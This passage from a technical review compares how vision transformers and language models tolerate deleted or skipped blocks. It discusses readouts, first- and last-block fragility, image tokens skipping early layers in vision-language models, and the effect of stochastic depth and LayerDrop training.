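| Normalisation, plus all layers in the first half | 85.1% | 65.7 |
| Normalisation, plus all layers in the second half | 85.2% | 64.5 |
| Normalisation, plus the query, key and value weights in the first third | 85.2% | 66.6 |

Marouani and colleagues conclude that separate weights for the class and patch tokens help most in the early blocks. But separating every layer in the first half adds only 0.1 points over separate normalisation alone, and doing so in the second half cancels the gain. The clearest benefit comes from separating the weights that prepare tokens for attention in the first third of the blocks. This benefit appears in segmentation, which uses the patch tokens, but not in classification. The class token's early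 presence therefore seems to affect the quality of the patch tokens more than the class prediction.

They also trained a version of CaiT, an earlier design in which the patch tokens pass through their blocks without a class token. Two extra attention layers at the end then gather information from the patches into a class token. This version reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 85.3% for the ordinary design. With a modification of attention that prevents abnormally long patch vectors, the CaiT version reached 85.2% and the ordinary design 85.4%.

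A vision transformer can therefore learn to classify almost as well without a class token in most of its layers. The loss is much smaller than the 5.6 points in the frozen ViT-Base, as expected when the weights can adapt. CaiT's class token also doesn't relay information between patches, yet CaiT with the modified attention matched or beat the ordinary design on some segmentation, depth and detection tests. Information from the patches can reach the prediction only through CaiT's last two layers, so deleting one of them may be riskier than deleting a late block of an ordinary vision transformer.

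### Averaging readouts

When the readout averages the patch tokens, the last block's updates to them do affect the prediction. Deleting that block removes the average of those updates. If all N patch updates have length u and point in the same direction, their average also has length u. If their directions are unrelated, it shrinks to about

u / √N

which is u/24 for 576 patches. Jacobs and colleagues found that patch updates in DINOv2 become more aligned in the late blocks, so averaging would not cancel them as thoroughly there. Patch tokens also change little in the late blocks, which should make deletions milder. It is hard to predict from this whether an averaging model depends on its last block more or less than a class-token model does.

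Training with a different readout can also change the patch tokens. Of the seven models Vilas and colleagues examined, the one trained with an averaging readout had the lowest share of patch tokens that identified the class on their own, 52.09%. Averaging can combine weak evidence from many patches, so no single patch token needs to identify the class by itself.

Changing the readout of an existing model is a poor way to compare the class token with averaged patch tokens. In *Lab Note*, for example, CLIP's accuracy was quite low with averaged patch tokens, while a probe on the final class token did better. A fair comparison would require training two models that differ only in their readout, then deleting each block in turn. Such a pair is feasible, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that both readouts can reach about the same accuracy. If only the class-token model tolerated losing its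 last block, the readout would explain part of the difference between vision transformers and language models.

### BERT and language decoders

BERT's class token works much like a vision transformer's, but BERT also learns to predict hidden words from its word tokens, so its training uses the last block's output for those tokens. An ordinary supervised vision transformer does not use the last block's output for its patch tokens. DINOv2 is closer to BERT because its training applies separate objectives to the class token and the patch tokens.

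A language decoder predicts the next word from the last position of the text, much as a vision transformer classifies an image from its class token. Unlike the class token, the last position cannot pass information between the other tokens, because they cannot attend to it.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late block at earlier positions of Llama 3.1 70B barely affected later predictions, except for a few blocks at the very top. Blocking attention between patches late in a vision transformer has a similarly small effect. In both cases, the tokens that supply information have mostly finished doing so, while the token that produces the prediction is still changing. The vision test is less severe, however, because the patch tokens kept their MLP layers and could still attend to the class token.

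## The first and last blocks in vision and language models

Vision transformers and language models are both sensitive to losing the first block, but only some language models are also sensitive to losing the last. The proposed explanations for the first block concern the vectors that enter the network, while those for the last block concern the output the network learned to produce.

### Raw embeddings and local context

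A word embedding depends only on the word and its position, and a patch embedding depends only on the patch's colours and position. Lad and colleagues describe the first block of a language model as an extension of this embedding step rather than a normal block. They argue that without it, the other blocks receive vectors unlike those they received in training. These vectors also lack information about neighbouring words, which early attention layers normally collect.

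Unfamiliar vectors could explain the fragility in vision models as well as language models. At the start of the network, the residual path holds only the embedding, so a single update can change it a lot. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and the first block adds an update of length 2 at right angles to it. Deleting that block turns the input to block 2 by 63 degrees. Later, when the vector has grown to length 10, deleting a right-angle update of length 2 turns the next block's input by only 11 degrees. This fits Viespoli and Nanni's finding that the first block usually turns its input the most.

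*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* suggests that the first layer's importance is general, because Veit and colleagues also found it in ResNets. However, Veit and colleagues' clearest peaks are at the downsampling blocks. Jastrzębski and colleagues provide better evidence, since they found fragile first blocks in two ResNet designs.

Missing context could also matter for both kinds of input, since a word fragment or a small patch of brown fur means little on its own. Early attention is mostly local in both kinds of network, and vision transformers lose considerable accuracy when patches cannot attend to each other in the first few blocks.

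Missing context is probably only part of the explanation. Swapping the first two blocks of a language model is catastrophic, even though both still run and the original first block can collect context one step later. This suggests that much of the damage comes from blocks receiving unfamiliar inputs. BERT-Base is a partial exception, because it kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues swapped its first and last blocks.

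Replacing the first block's update with its average over many inputs could separate the two explanations. The average restores what the update has in common across inputs but adds no information about the current input. If most of the damage disappeared, unfamiliar vectors would be the main cause.

### Image tokens that skip the early blocks of a language model

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, provide another way to test whether early blocks are fragile because of their position or because they process raw embeddings. A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, processes the image, and a small network called the connector converts the output into vectors of the right length for a language model. The language model receives these image tokens together with the words of the question. By then, the image tokens have already passed through many blocks of another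 network. They should therefore be able to skip the language model's early blocks if those blocks are fragile because they process raw embeddings. If position is the cause, skipping the blocks should be as harmful for image tokens as for words.

In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026), Palacios, Basile and colleagues tested this on several models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B. They carried the image vectors unchanged past the skipped blocks and stopped text tokens in those blocks from attending to the image vectors. The text tokens still passed through every block.

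They averaged the results over six benchmarks and scaled them so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with no image tokens in any block scores 0. On the VQAv2 benchmark, for example, LLaVA-7B answers 76.6% of questions correctly with the image and 42.4% without it, so a scaled score of 0.9 would mean about 73% correct.

Skipping the first six blocks left the average score above 0.9 in all three models. Performance fell to chance only when the image tokens skipped about half of the network. Palacios and colleagues also skipped windows of five consecutive blocks for image tokens at different depths. The most harmful windows were around layer 8 of 32 in LLaVA-7B, layer 16 of 36 in OneVision-4B and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B, while windows at the beginning or end had no effect.

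On six text-only benchmarks, by contrast, skipping a few early blocks reduced performance to near-random levels, and the models tolerated small windows of skipped blocks only in their second half. Palacios and colleagues attribute part of the difference to detokenization, the early assembly of word pieces into words and phrases, which is unnecessary for image tokens. A block in the same position can therefore be fragile for one kind of input but not for another.

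The two tests are not quite equivalent, though, because the token that produces the answer also skips the blocks in the text test but passes through all of them in the image test. A better control would give the model a written passage and a question, and skip the early blocks only for the passage's tokens. If performance still collapsed, the kind of input would have to explain the contrast with image tokens.

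The image test also doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, unfamiliar vectors and missing context. Both predict that image tokens can skip the early blocks, because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches and the connector has learned to produce vectors that the language model can use.

Image tokens still need some processing inside the language model before the text uses them. Palacios and colleagues blocked attention from text to image tokens in layers 6 to 12 of OneVision-4B without reducing performance. But performance fell sharply when the image tokens also skipped those layers.

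Llama-3.2-Vision-90B receives images differently, through cross-attention layers added between the blocks of a language model whose weights stayed fixed during visual training. The model scored 103.5% of its normal average when only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 were active, and 39.5% when only the earlier and later ones were. Images can therefore enter mainly through the middle layers even when the language model's weights have not been trained on images.

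### Conditions for skipping blocks

Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*, tried to predict when image tokens can skip blocks without harm. They distinguish late entry, in which image tokens join the text only after several blocks, from early exit, in which image tokens are dropped before the last block. Late entry should be safe if the skipped blocks barely change the image vectors and text tokens attend little to the image tokens in those blocks. For early exit, low attention from the text is enough, because the output is text and nothing else uses the image tokens.

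To measure change, they use the cosine distance between the vectors before and after a block, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. One of their theorems relates this distance to performance. Let Z be the correct answer, and let Xₗ₋₁ and Xₗ be the vectors before and after block l, scaled to length 1. If their average distance is below ε/2, then

E‖E[Z | Xₗ] − E[Z | Xₗ₋₁]‖² < 2(α² + β²)ε

where α and β limit how quickly the best prediction can change as either vector changes. The theorem compares the best predictions anyone could make from the two vectors. It does not guarantee that the frozen blocks after them will make equally good predictions.

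The table gives accuracy on general questions about images when the image tokens enter late. The last column gives the share of image tokens with a distance below 0.05 at layer 4.

| Model | No blocks skipped | 4 skipped | 8 skipped | 12 skipped | Tokens that barely change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.4% | 55.3% | 37.0% | 26.1% | 97.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.2% | 77.9% | 74.7% | 50.1% | 96.5% |
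| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 77.0% | 72.1% | 63.0% | 51.4% | 97.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 82.3% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 52.6% | 92.5% |

The two LLaVA-1.5 models perform almost as well when image tokens skip the first four blocks, which agrees with the results of Palacios and colleagues. Qwen 2.5 VL, however, loses almost 24 points with the same change. Processing images with a vision encoder first is therefore not enough to make the early blocks dispensable in every model.

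The distances also don't reliably predict how much accuracy falls when blocks are skipped. At layer 4, the average distance is 0.006 in LLaVA-NeXT and 0.025 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, yet skipping four blocks lowers LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on questions about text and documents from 70.3% to 54.0%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's only from 57.9% to 56.4%. Small changes can also add up across blocks. A distance of 0.025 is a turn of about 13 degrees, so four such turns in the same direction would come to about 51 degrees.

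Hartman and colleagues conclude that how late image tokens can enter the language model depends on the model and the task. In captioning, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved when its image tokens skipped eight blocks. Its CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, rose from 0.82 to 0.90, whereas Qwen 2.5 VL's fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.37.

Letting image tokens exit early did little harm if they had passed through enough layers first. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 73.9% on general questions when the image tokens exited at layer 20 of 40, and between 78.0% and 78.7% when they exited at layer 24 or later. The last blocks of a vision-language model thus matter mainly for the text tokens that produce the answer, just as the last block of a vision transformer matters only for the tokens that its readout uses.

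### The training objective and the last block

In a language decoder, the vector at each position starts by representing the current word and has to end by predicting the next one, whereas a vision transformer's class token only has to collect evidence about the class. The decoder therefore needs late blocks that turn general features of the text into scores for particular words, and deleting the last of these blocks could spoil the output. If this argument is right, next-token prediction makes the last blocks sensitive to deletion, and a model that predicts images piece by piece should have the same sensitivity.

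Palacios and colleagues observed such a conversion in vision-language models. They showed the models images from ten classes and asked for the class as a multiple-choice answer. They reassigned the letters for every image, so "dog" could be A for one image and B for the next. For the vector of the last token in each prompt, they measured the share of its 30 nearest neighbours that came from images of the same class. In LLaVA-7B, the share peaked at 0.9 at layer 12, then fell below 0.4 in later layers as the vectors regrouped by answer letter.

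On other multiple-choice questions, a linear probe roughly matched the full model's accuracy from about 40% of the way through LLaVA-7B, but the model's own readout became accurate only later. The late blocks evidently convert an answer already present into a form the readout can use.

However, training a model to predict the next token is not enough to make its last blocks fragile. GPT-2 and Pythia are both trained this way, but swapping the last two blocks was catastrophic only in Pythia, so other differences between the models must also matter.

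### Where image models have their best features

Most of the evidence from image models comes from linear probes at different depths. If the last blocks specialise in the training task, the best features for other tasks should come from earlier blocks.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested language models on 32 tasks, including classifying and grouping texts. An intermediate block gave better features than the last one on nearly every task, with average gains of 2% to 16%. They then fitted ImageNet probes to five image models. Accuracy rose all the way to the last block in the supervised ViT, the self-supervised DINOv2, and BEiT and MAE, which learn to reconstruct hidden patches. The fifth model, AIM, learns to predict each patch from the ones before it, and its features were best in the middle, as in language models.

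Skean and colleagues also measured how widely the vectors of an input spread across different directions. If Z is the matrix of token vectors, λᵢ are the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, and pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of their total, the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With two directions, the entropy S is 0.69 if each holds half of the total and 0.06 if one holds 99%. Entropy dips in the middle blocks of both the language model Pythia and AIM. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each piece from earlier ones, causes this pattern in both text and images. They also cite work that found strong intermediate features, including iGPT, an earlier model that predicts images pixel by pixel.

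Skean and colleagues' own results for BERT complicate this conclusion. BERT learns to fill in hidden words and is not autoregressive, but they report that its intermediate features are better than its final ones, as in every other language architecture they tested. BEiT has a similar objective for images, yet its features are best at the end, so something other than autoregression must account for the difference between the two models.

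The choice of test images matters too. The supervised ViT learned to classify photographs like those in ImageNet, so an ImageNet probe favours its last block. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) used 18 datasets in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, which also include drawings, microscope images and deliberately corrupted photographs. They averaged the patch tokens, left out the class token, and probed eight points inside every block.

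The table covers the models with 307 million parameters. The last column gives the number of datasets on which either the last block's output or the inside of its MLP layer matched the best result at any depth. Since the other six points in that block could also have been best, the counts are minimums.

| Model | Average accuracy at the last block's output | Average gain from the best point | Datasets where the last block was best |
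|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0% | 4.4 points | 0 of 18 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0% | 2.4 points | 4 of 18 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8% | 1.7 points | 9 of 18 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4% | 1.8 points | 8 of 18 |

AIMv2, a successor to AIM, is the only autoregressive model in the table, but its results do not stand out. Its last block was best more often than the last blocks of ViT and DINOv2. One possible reason is that AIMv2 has a separate decoder that predicts patches and words from the image encoder's output, so the encoder's last blocks do not have to do the conversion.

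The readout may explain the result for the supervised ViT. The model classifies from its class token, so training did not use the last block's patch-token outputs, which the readout averages.

Odonnat and colleagues found that intermediate features helped most when the test images differed most from the training images. When they trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, the best features came from earlier in the model as the corruption increased. Intermediate blocks also gave the best features on unfamiliar kinds of images before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily to the last block. They caution that their comparisons between models are observational, because the models differ in many ways at once.

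CLIP-style encoders are further evidence that autoregression is not necessary for strong intermediate features. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model in *Perception Encoder* and found that its best features for many tasks were in intermediate blocks. These features rivalled AIMv2's on language tasks and DINOv2's on spatial tasks, such as estimating depth. The best block varied by task, and the model needed further training to make these features available at its output.

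A broader version of the argument about training objectives fits most of these results. The last blocks may specialise in the output that training requires, such as a word, a class or a match with a caption. Their features would then be more useful for similar tasks than for others. But if every kind of training produces specialised last blocks, specialisation alone cannot explain why these blocks are more fragile in some language models than in vision transformers.

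Self-supervised models can also have their best spatial features in the last block. In *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) used linear regression to predict each patch's distance from the camera in 100 indoor photographs. The predictions from DINOv3-Large improved steadily towards its last block.

That result may partly reflect the method. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each image and block, using all 1,024 components of the patch vectors. At the dataset's original resolution of 640 by 480 pixels, an image has only 1,200 patches, so even random vectors would appear to explain about 85% of the variation if the fit were measured on the patches used to fit the regression. A second comparison avoids this problem. Pairs of scenes that differed more in their layout of distances had average patch vectors that differed more, and this relationship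 also became stronger with depth.

### Good features and a working readout

A deletion test keeps the original readout, so accuracy can fall even when a probe, which is a new classifier, can identify the class from the vectors that enter the deleted block. Suppose the vector that enters the last block is (1, 0) for a cat and (−1, 0) for a dog. The last block moves this information to the second component, which gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the readout predicts a cat if the second component is positive. A probe on the earlier vectors would separate the two animals perfectly. But if the last block is deleted, the second component is 0 for both, and the original readout cannot tell them apart.

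Trained models show the same gap between the original readout and new classifiers. The middle blocks of language models provide excellent features for new classifiers, but the original readout's predictions from them are very uncertain. Similarly, ViT-Base with four blocks removed failed with its original readout but not with new ones.

The last block can also produce the best features and still add little to the network's accuracy. If a probe reaches 84% before the last block and 85% after it, removing that block may lower the network's accuracy by only about one point. Probe accuracy rises steadily in ViT and DINOv2, but removing their last block could still do little harm.

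Deleting the last block of AIM and of BEiT would test whether autoregressive training makes the end of a network fragile. An experimenter could measure how much worse AIM then predicts the next patch with its own readout, and how much worse BEiT predicts hidden patches. Much greater damage in AIM would support the autoregressive explanation, while similar damage in both would suggest that the fragility comes from having to predict patches, whether next or hidden.

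## How training with dropped blocks affects the comparison

A network may tolerate deleted blocks because it was trained with blocks missing. Stochastic depth, a method that skips random blocks during training, increases this tolerance, and at least one of the vision transformers in the deletion tests used it. If image models are usually trained this way and language models are not, part of the difference in their tolerance could come from the training method rather than the type of data.

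### Skipping blocks at random

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, introduced the method to make very deep ResNets faster and easier to train. For every small batch of training images, a random draw decides which blocks run. Apart from a nonlinearity after the addition, block l then computes

yₗ = yₗ₋₁ + bₗ fₗ(yₗ₋₁)

where bₗ is 1 with probability pₗ and 0 otherwise. When bₗ is 0, only the residual connection remains, exactly as in a deletion test.

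After training, every block runs on every image. A block that ran in half of the training steps would then add twice as much on average as it did during training, so Huang and colleagues multiply its update by pₗ, the probability that the block ran in a training step. A program can instead divide the update by pₗ whenever the block runs during training, which also keeps the average update the same in training and testing and needs no change afterwards.

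The probability of running usually falls with depth. For L blocks, Huang and colleagues use

pₗ = 1 − (l / L)(1 − p_L)

with p_L, the value for the last block, set to 0.5. They reason that later blocks need the simple features that early blocks extract, so the early blocks should nearly always be present. In a ResNet with 54 blocks, training skips the first block less than 1% of the time and the last block half of the time, and about 40 blocks run on average. This saved about a quarter of the training time. It also lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25%, but on ImageNet the error was slightly higher, at 21.98% against 21.78%.

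The table shows how often blocks would be missing from a 12-block network, first if every block has a drop rate of 0.1, and then if the rate rises in equal steps to 0.1 at the last block.

| Share of training passes in which | Same rate for all blocks | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 blocks run | 28% | 51% |
| Exactly one block is missing | 38% | 36% |
| Four or more blocks are missing | 2.6% | 0.3% |
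| The first block is missing | 10% | 0.8% |
| The last block is missing | 10% | 10% |

With either schedule, more than a third of training resembles running the finished network with one block deleted. The rising schedule prepares the network far better for losing its last block than its first. In deletion tests, vision transformers also tolerate losing their last block better than their first.

The drop rate alone does not determine how often a model trains with whole blocks missing. If training skips attention and MLP layers independently, each with probability 0.1, only 8% of passes use all 24 layers, but any given block is skipped entirely in only 1% of passes.

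### Drop rates of the tested models

| Model | Blocks skipped during training? |
|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | Yes, with a rate that rises to 0.1 |
| Original ViT | Unconfirmed |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | Unconfirmed |
| SwinV2 | Unconfirmed |
| ResNets in the main tests by Veit and colleagues | No |
| GPT-2, Pythia, Llama2 and BERT | Unconfirmed |

"Unconfirmed" means that the model may or may not have used the method. The rate for DeiT comes from *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023), which combines pretrained DeiT models of several sizes. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) reports that DeiT's rate is progressive and that a uniform rate of 0.05 gave DeiT-Small the same performance. GPT-2's training used dropout, which disables individual units rather than the whole blocks that stochastic depth skips.

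Deeper models may also be trained with higher drop rates. With DeiT's default rate, the models in *Going deeper with Image Transformers* trained well up to 18 blocks and became unstable beyond that. Raising the rate allowed further gains up to 24 blocks. If developers raise the rate for deeper vision transformers, those models will have trained with missing blocks more often, and a comparison of deep and shallow models will partly reflect their drop rates. This is another reason to be cautious about the link Viespoli and Nanni draw between depth and tolerance.

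Stochastic depth is an obvious possible reason why DeiT-Base tolerated the loss of four blocks in their tests and ViT-Base did not, but the rest of the training recipe differs too. Even if stochastic depth always skipped whole blocks, four or more would have been missing in only about 0.3% of DeiT's training passes. It could therefore explain DeiT's tolerance only if training with one or two missing blocks also helps when more are missing.

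### A sweep of drop rates in one architecture

Jacobs and colleagues trained the same architecture, ViT-Base with 14-pixel patches, from scratch on CIFAR-100 at drop rates from 0 to 0.9. Each model used the same rate at every depth. As the rate rose, the vectors after different blocks became more similar to one another, and the models classified images more accurately.

Raptor, their surrogate with a few shared blocks, also reproduced the internal vectors better when the original model had trained with a higher drop rate. To score the fit, they rescaled and shifted each of Raptor's vectors, then measured the share of variation in the original vectors that the adjusted ones explained. A surrogate could therefore score well even if its vectors had the right directions but the wrong lengths.

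Jacobs and colleagues excluded the models with drop rates of 0.7 to 0.9 from this analysis because their training behaved abnormally. Too few blocks may have been running. At a rate of 0.7, an average of only 3.6 of the 12 blocks run in each pass. At 0.9, the average falls to 1.2, and in 28% of passes no blocks run, so the class token receives nothing from the image.

The sweep did not test deleting blocks, and measuring the cosine similarity between a block's input and output cannot replace that test. A block that barely changes the direction of its input can still matter a great deal, and a block that changes it a lot may be unnecessary. For example, suppose a block receives (10, 0) and adds (0, 10), but the readout uses only the first component. The similarity is only 0.71, but deleting the block does no harm.

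A good surrogate doesn't show that a network tolerates deletion, because Raptor's shared blocks have learned to approximate the original blocks' computation, whereas deletion removes it. The fit may also improve indirectly, because stochastic depth helps prevent overfitting and overfitted networks are harder to imitate. Deleting each of the 12 blocks in turn from the models in the sweep would test directly whether a higher drop rate made them more tolerant of deletion.

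### ResNets with and without dropped blocks

Veit and colleagues repeated their single-block deletions on a ResNet trained with stochastic depth. It tolerated them only slightly better than the ordinary ResNet, and the improvement was mainly at the downsampling blocks. Deleting any other block already had almost no effect on the ordinary ResNet, so there was little left to improve. This also shows that a residual network can tolerate the loss of a block without being trained with stochastic depth.

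The effect is much larger when many blocks are skipped. Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without stochastic depth, then skipped growing numbers of blocks in both networks. Average accuracy fell far less in the network trained with stochastic depth.

The choice of blocks still mattered a great deal. With 37 of the 54 blocks skipped, the best and worst sets Korol and colleagues tried differed by almost 50 percentage points. Their method never skips the first block of a stage, so it does not test the places where Veit and colleagues saw an improvement.

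### LayerDrop in language models

In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) applied the same idea to text transformers and called it LayerDrop. They wanted to train one large model and later cut it to any depth without retraining. LayerDrop skips every block at the same rate, usually 0.2, whereas Huang and colleagues' stochastic depth mostly spares the early blocks. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* treats the two as the same technique despite this difference.

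To prepare a model of N blocks for running with only r of them, Fan and colleagues derive a drop rate of

1 − r / N

which makes the average depth during training equal to the final depth. Cutting 16 blocks to 8 would call for a rate of 0.5. In practice, models trained at 0.2 tolerated more than the formula suggests. After Fan and colleagues removed every other block from a 16-block language model, its validation perplexity was 20.78, and fine-tuning the shortened model improved this only to 20.56. At a rate of 0.2, eight or more blocks are missing in just 0.7% of training passes. Practice with small gaps therefore does seem to carry over to larger ones, which makes stochastic depth a more plausible cause of DeiT's tolerance. Higher rates still helped when Fan and colleagues removed a large share of the blocks.

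They also pruned models trained without LayerDrop, and these performed poorly on language modelling, translation and summarisation. This is the most direct evidence that dropping blocks in training can greatly change how a transformer responds to heavy deletion. It is consistent with Blagoev and colleagues' finding of smaller losses in models that had skipped blocks during training.

Even with LayerDrop, however, the first and last blocks were still the most important. Fan and colleagues cut the 16-block model to random sets of 8 blocks and, for each block, averaged the perplexity of 20 such models that lacked it. If the 16-block model was trained with LayerDrop like the others, it had run without its first and last blocks as often as without any middle one, so a lack of such training would not explain why removing them does more harm. Fan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the role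 of these blocks in processing the input and preparing a prediction over the vocabulary.

### Vision transformers at higher drop rates

No matched pair of vision transformers provides an equally direct test, but two studies of ViT-Base suggest that training with dropped blocks has a large effect. Freiberger and colleagues fine-tuned their model with LayerDrop at a rate of 0.2, and it still scored above 70% with three blocks missing. The model that Viespoli and Nanni tested fell below 60% with only two missing. Both models were trained on ImageNet-21k before standard ImageNet. However, the studies chose the blocks differently, and the ranking that Viespoli and Nanni used worked poorly for ViT-Base, so LayerDrop may account for only part of the gap.

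*Stitchable Neural Networks* trained DeiT-Base with a block drop rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, then tested three ways of removing half of the blocks.

| Blocks removed | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| Every other block | 72.7% |
| Last six | 52.7% |
| First six | 0.2% |

The network keeps most of its accuracy when the missing blocks are spread out. It still classifies more than half of the images correctly without its second half, but its accuracy is close to chance without its first half.

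The drop schedule could explain part of this difference between the two halves. Under the schedule of Huang and colleagues, the drop rate rises with depth. If whole blocks were skipped at once, the last six would be missing together in about 0.35% of training passes, roughly 900 times as often as the first six. But removing six alternating blocks did the least harm, even though they would be missing together less often than the last six. If the drop rate was the same at every depth, all three sets of blocks were missing equally often in training, and the whole difference must come from the positions of the missing blocks.

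Training with the higher drop rate of 0.5, instead of DeiT's usual 0.1, may have made the model only modestly more robust to losing blocks. The standard DeiT-Base, trained at 0.1, kept 67.8% accuracy after Viespoli and Nanni deleted five blocks chosen by similarity. The version trained at 0.5 kept 72.7% after losing six. The two tests removed different blocks, so they do not isolate the effect of the rate.

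### How much of the difference it could explain

Vision transformers and language models both tolerate the loss of one middle block, so there is little difference there for stochastic depth to explain. They differ more on the last block, which vision transformers can usually lose while some language models cannot. Stochastic depth could contribute to this difference, because a schedule whose drop rate rises with depth skips the last block most often and so could make an image model less dependent on it. DeiT-Base lost little accuracy without its last block, which is consistent with this explanation.

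Training with dropped blocks probably doesn't account for the whole difference at the end of the network. The ResNets that Veit and colleagues trained without stochastic depth also tolerated the removal of their last block. In a study of dropping blocks at a uniform rate, Fan and colleagues found that the last block of a language model remained important. The readout and the training objective are therefore at least equally plausible causes. The twelve vision transformers that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested would provide a third check if they were trained without stochastic depth.

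When many blocks are missing, differences in training could account for much of the difference between two models. Comparing DeiT-Base with a language model that never skipped blocks in training would then be unfair, even if both lost the same share of their depth. This caution does not apply to a full reordering of the blocks, because LayerDrop did not prepare ViT-Base for that.

Training three otherwise identical vision transformers would settle much of this: one without dropped blocks, one with a uniform drop rate, and one with a drop rate that rises with depth but has the same average. If only the third model could lose its last block with little loss of accuracy, the rising schedule would explain the tolerance. If all three could, something else would have to explain it.
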